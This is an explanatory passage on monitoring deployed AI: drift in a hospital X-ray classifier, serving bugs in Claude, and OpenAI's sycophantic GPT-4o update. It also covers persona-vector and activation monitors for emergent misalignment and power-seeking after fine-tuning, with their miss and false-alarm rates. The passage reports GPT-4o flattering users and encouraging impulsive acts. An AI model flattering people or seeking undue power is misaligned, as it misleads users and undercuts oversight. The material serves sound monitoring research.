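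For the audit, doctors who can't see the classifier's scores diagnose 200 random images from the new machines and 200 from the others. The classifier is wrong on 40 of the first group (20%) and 18 of the second (9%). That gives an overall error rate of 12.3%, but with samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 16%. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier has crossed the limit, though it is clearly doing badly on images from the new machines.

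The hospital switches off the flags for the new machines and keeps them for the others. Recalibration would not help, because the classifier has become worse at reading these images. The vendor retrains it on labelled images from the new machines, then tests it on other images from those machines and on the old test set. If the error rate on the new machines has fallen to about 10% and performance elsewhere is unchanged, the hospital can turn the flags back on.

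The old reference window contains no images from the new machines, so continuing to use it would keep the drift alarm on. The hospital audits the first month with the new version, then resets the reference window to that month.

Now suppose that staff tire of the alarm and reset the reference after 40 days without an audit. The reference then includes the new machines, so the drift score returns to normal. The MMC+ drift score did the same at Massachusetts General Hospital while the classifier still did poorly on enlarged hearts. If staff also accept the month's 12.3% error as normal and allow the usual 3-point rise, the limit becomes 15.3%. Another change could then raise the error to 15.2% without an alarm, and a second reset would raise the limit to 18.2%, twice the original error rate.

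The brain tumor test shows how this can happen with real models. Version 7 scored 0.742 on the fixed test set, and the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five because each was worse than version 7, the last release. Afdideh and colleagues then tried allowing small declines. At a tolerance of about 0.019, version 8 passed and became the new standard, and versions 9 to 12 passed too. Version 12 scored 0.044 below version 7, more than twice the tolerance. If version 7 had remained the standard, the same tolerance would have let through version 8 at most.

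Never resetting is also risky, because an alarm that is always on can't signal a second failure. The hospital can avoid both problems by updating its reference for drift after each audit but keeping its limit on errors fixed unless someone responsible for patients' safety decides to change it.

### What the law requires

In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. Afdideh and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can describe planned changes and their acceptance criteria in advance, then make the changes covered by an authorized plan without a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture gradual decline because drift doesn't count as an adverse event. The EU's binding Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. According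 to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Article 72 of the EU AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, subject to the Act's transition periods. The EU has no full equivalent of the American plans, although Article 43(4) of the Act exempts documented, predetermined changes from a new conformity assessment. Harvey writes in *Sharp focus* (2026) that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026, and that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

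## Unforeseen failures in language-model services

Unlike the chest X-ray classifier, a chatbot receives any text a user types and replies with more text. It has no fixed classes, so the company can't count how often it predicts each one, and two correct replies to the same question may share almost no words. The company seldom gets later confirmation that a reply was right, as a hospital might from a patient's eventual diagnosis. Often it has only the user's reaction, such as a click on a thumbs-up button.

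The service also changes often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides the model, the service includes a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), software that stores the conversation, and software that picks each token. A harmful change to any of these is a serving fault.

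Many of these failures are *unforeseen*, meaning that nobody had written a test or trained a detector for them. A new failure may look nothing like the ones a detector was trained on, so a probe for cyberattack requests would probably not detect that a chatbot has started flattering its users. A general measure of change, such as the distance between this week's replies and last month's, could detect the shift. But this measure also changes after deliberate updates, and it is only a number, so someone still has to read the replies to find out what changed.

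### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude models.

On August 5, 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going by mistake to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4.

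On August 25, a faulty setting caused some servers to start assigning high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected how the software picks tokens. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random from the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so that token sometimes dropped out of the draw. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the operation that finds the most likely tokens. The operation gave wrong results only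 for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspects that it affected some requests to two other models. It does not report the share of traffic affected by this bug or by the one that produced stray characters.

Anthropic's usual checks are benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. They did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Users noticed it, but their reports in early August looked like normal variation in feedback. By late August, the reports were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic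 change.

A fault in a small share of requests barely changes the average success rate. Suppose misrouting lowered the success rate on some task from 80% to 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 points, while chance alone typically moves the result of a 1,000-question evaluation by about 1.3 points. Even with 16% misrouted, it would fall by only 1.6 points. Comparing 1,000 correctly routed requests with 1,000 misrouted ones would show the full 10-point gap, about five times the typical effect of chance, but an engineer would have to think of splitting the results that way.

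User complaints can also fail to reveal a fault that affects few users. Suppose a service has 100,000 users a day, 100 of them complain on a normal day, and 2% of people who get a bad reply complain about it. A fault that affects 16% of users would add 320 complaints, but one that affects 0.8% would add only 16, which is easy to mistake for normal daily variation.

### Three changes to Claude Code

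In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code had got worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these reports to three changes in the product around the model. It lists the models affected but gives no traffic shares.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the wait was sometimes so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

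On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

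Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is only one user, but his habits suggest that Anthropic's tests may have given idle sessions too little weight.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

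After the 2025 bugs, the company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on live systems. But its evaluations and its staff's own use did not at first reproduce the 2026 problems either. It credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

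OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies using reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

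The evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no release check measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, so the failure was unforeseen only in that nobody had built a release test for it.

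In this feedback loop, users' clicks helped train the model and then helped evaluate it, so the evaluation had the same bias as the training. A model whose flattery attracted clicks would do well in both. A monitor that tracked only the thumbs-up rate might even have shown an improvement.

OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that ChatGPT was giving sycophantic replies. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but the company has not stated how many received such replies.

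### Which signals could have revealed the faults

Neither company's account includes monitoring data from these incidents, so the table below is mostly inferred from how each fault worked. The stray characters, the repetition and the odd tool choices come from Anthropic's accounts. Users' prompts would probably have looked normal in all seven cases.

| Fault | Activations on a stored test prompt | Output statistics |
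|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | May change, but only if the test reaches a wrong server | Slightly worse overall, much worse on one type of server |
| Stray characters | Probably stable until a wrong token appears | Unexpected characters and syntax errors rise |
| Likeliest token missing | Stable until a wrong token appears | Replies to fixed prompts change now and then |
| Lower reasoning effort | Change once the reasoning gets shorter | Reasoning length and waiting time fall |
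| Deleted reasoning | Stable, unless the test includes an hour's pause | Repetition and odd tool choices rise |
| Length limits | Change, because the system prompt changed | Replies get shorter |
| Sycophantic update | Change, because the weights changed | Praise and agreement rise, if anyone counts them |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends detecting silent changes in a model's outputs by monitoring the length of replies, their similarity in meaning to earlier replies, and task-specific measures of quality. Counting error messages doesn't help, because a fluent but wrong reply doesn't trigger a server error.

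The rate of unexpected characters is probably the easiest of these statistics to use. If one English reply in 100,000 normally contains Thai script and a bug raises that to one in 1,000, a day with 100,000 replies has about 100 cases instead of one. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The test will catch the same fault if it recurs, but not a fault that produces fluent English.

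Reply length would have been less useful to monitor, even though it probably changed at once. An engineer who got an alarm about shorter replies on April 16 would have dismissed it, because the change was meant to shorten replies. The alarm could not have shown that the code had also got worse.

Deleting the reasoning also had effects outside the replies. The service saves money by storing a copy of the conversation for the next request to reuse, but with the reasoning gone, requests no longer matched the copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A log of failed matches, split by how long each session had been idle, might have pointed to the bug before the complaints did.

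### Persona vectors

Activations could in principle reveal a change in a model's character. InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character* (2025) reported on Anthropic's research into *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. A developer starts from a description of the trait and has the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait or to suppress it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

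v = average activations of replies with the trait − average activations of replies without it

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 replies per trait. To take a reading from a new reply, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the activations a over the reply's tokens and calculates the projection:

reading = a · v

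Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) in sycophantic replies and (1, 0) in the others. The difference between these averages is v = (2, 1). The dot product with v is 7 for a typical sycophantic reply and 2 for a typical reply without the trait. A new reply with activations (2, 1) scores 5, which is more than halfway from the typical score without the trait to the typical sycophantic score.

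According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors can predict how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task will change its personality. For example, training a model on a harmful task such as deleting files can make it respond maliciously to unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured how well such readings detect this effect. They tracked seven traits while fine-tuning four open models, and tested their monitors on 468 saved versions of the models from held-back datasets. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. At that rate, a service that ran one such check a day would get about seven false alarms a year.

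Harmless fine-tuning also moved the readings substantially in one test, although the pattern across the seven traits still separated harmless from dangerous training. The readings may give little early warning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Nghiem and colleagues' internal measure detected drift at about the stage of training when the replies became measurably worse.

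Kaplan compared the two kinds of evidence directly. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of harmful answers, and asked whether the model would take more resources or power than a task needed. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable replies, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
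|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the replies hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful, while the activation readings moved steadily from the start. However, Kaplan took those readings with reasoning off, and they agree with the replies from that mode. A customer who can turn reasoning off would find the same drift by asking questions, so the result doesn't show that activations reveal something no outside test could. A company that lowers its default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in March 2026, could in principle expose hidden drift of this kind, though Anthropic's account gives no sign that this happened.

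Kaplan also measured his test's false-alarm rate by comparing each version of a model with itself. On these questions, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a difference, as expected at the 5% level. With reasoning on, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the change had to be 6.5 to 8 points for the same chance of detection.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure for turning traits into vectors fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead. The paper leaves open whether the vectors work in other models and whether they still work after fine-tuning.

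Like a probe, a persona vector needs a named trait. A sycophancy vector might well have flagged the GPT-4o update, but a developer who had thought of building one could also have written a sycophancy test. Other measures need no named trait, but they can raise false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) monitored a small model during training with statistics that include the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions its last-layer activations use. The monitor raised false alarms on healthy training runs in all three rounds of testing, even with thresholds at 12 to 20 standard deviations. Healthy runs with different random starting points differed from one another by more than the normal variation within a run. The alarms also gave no useful lead time over measuring the model's prediction error.

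### Testing a service from outside

A customer can send the same prompts to a service every few hours and compare the replies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this with 800 short requests per check. An encoder turns each reply into a vector, and for each prompt the monitor calculates the *energy distance* between old replies X and new replies Y:

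E = 2 × average distance between X and Y − average distance within X − average distance within Y

The method adds up the distances across prompts, uses a permutation test to get a p-value, and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, a switch to less precise weights and a change of serving software at the next check. A small change in *temperature*, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, one provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch.

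Leshin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. At another provider, nearly every check in November 2025 set off an alarm. The provider may have kept changing something, or its hardware may produce enough randomness to cause false alarms.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely first tokens. In the laboratory, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 *endpoints* (addresses at which a provider offers a model to other companies' software) and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't confirm any of them. Two providers declined to share details and two didn't reply, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

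Most services don't report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the model can break this tie, so that the reply always starts with the same token. The method samples three replies to each of five such prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered open models.

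With only three replies and two equally likely tokens, all the replies match one time in four even when nothing has changed. In their live test, the researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public change log directly confirms one, in which a different model had replaced the original.

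These tests would probably have missed several of the incidents. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a check with 800 requests would include only about six bad ones. None of the tests leaves a conversation idle for an hour, so they would not have triggered the deletion of reasoning. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the interface that other companies' software uses, so a monitor on that interface would have had nothing to detect. The tests would almost certainly have detected that the GPT-4o update changed the model, though they might not have shown how.

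Monitoring long conversations is harder still. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set alarm thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate and replayed sessions with a known change. The best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance. In live dialogues, quality fell from the first turn even when nothing else changed, so there was no stable period to use as a reference. Alarm rules developed on one model also failed on two others. On one of these, a rule caught 11 of 18 drifting conversations but raised false alarms in 6 of 12 stable ones.

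### Privacy, storage and access

Prompts can contain medical questions, company secrets and private quarrels. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, and in 2025 this kept them from examining the replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. A complaint can therefore provide evidence as well as a warning, because the user has chosen to share the conversation. Fixed test prompts avoid the privacy problem but cover only the cases their writers thought of.

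A chat service would have far more activations to store than a hospital. A model with 4,096 activations per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 8 kilobytes per token per layer. For a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, storing one layer takes about 8 terabytes. Averaging the activations over each conversation reduces this to 8 gigabytes, and keeping only seven trait readings reduces it to a few dozen megabytes. But a company that keeps only those readings can't later check those conversations for an eighth trait.

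A customer who can't see a model's activations often can't get token probabilities either. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached in 2025 returned them. Providers can also make outside tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on one popular gateway, although a test needs only one. Running the test with tied tokens every hour still costs only about 50 cents per endpoint a year. A customer can use it to detect that a service has changed, but has to ask the provider what changed and whether it matters.
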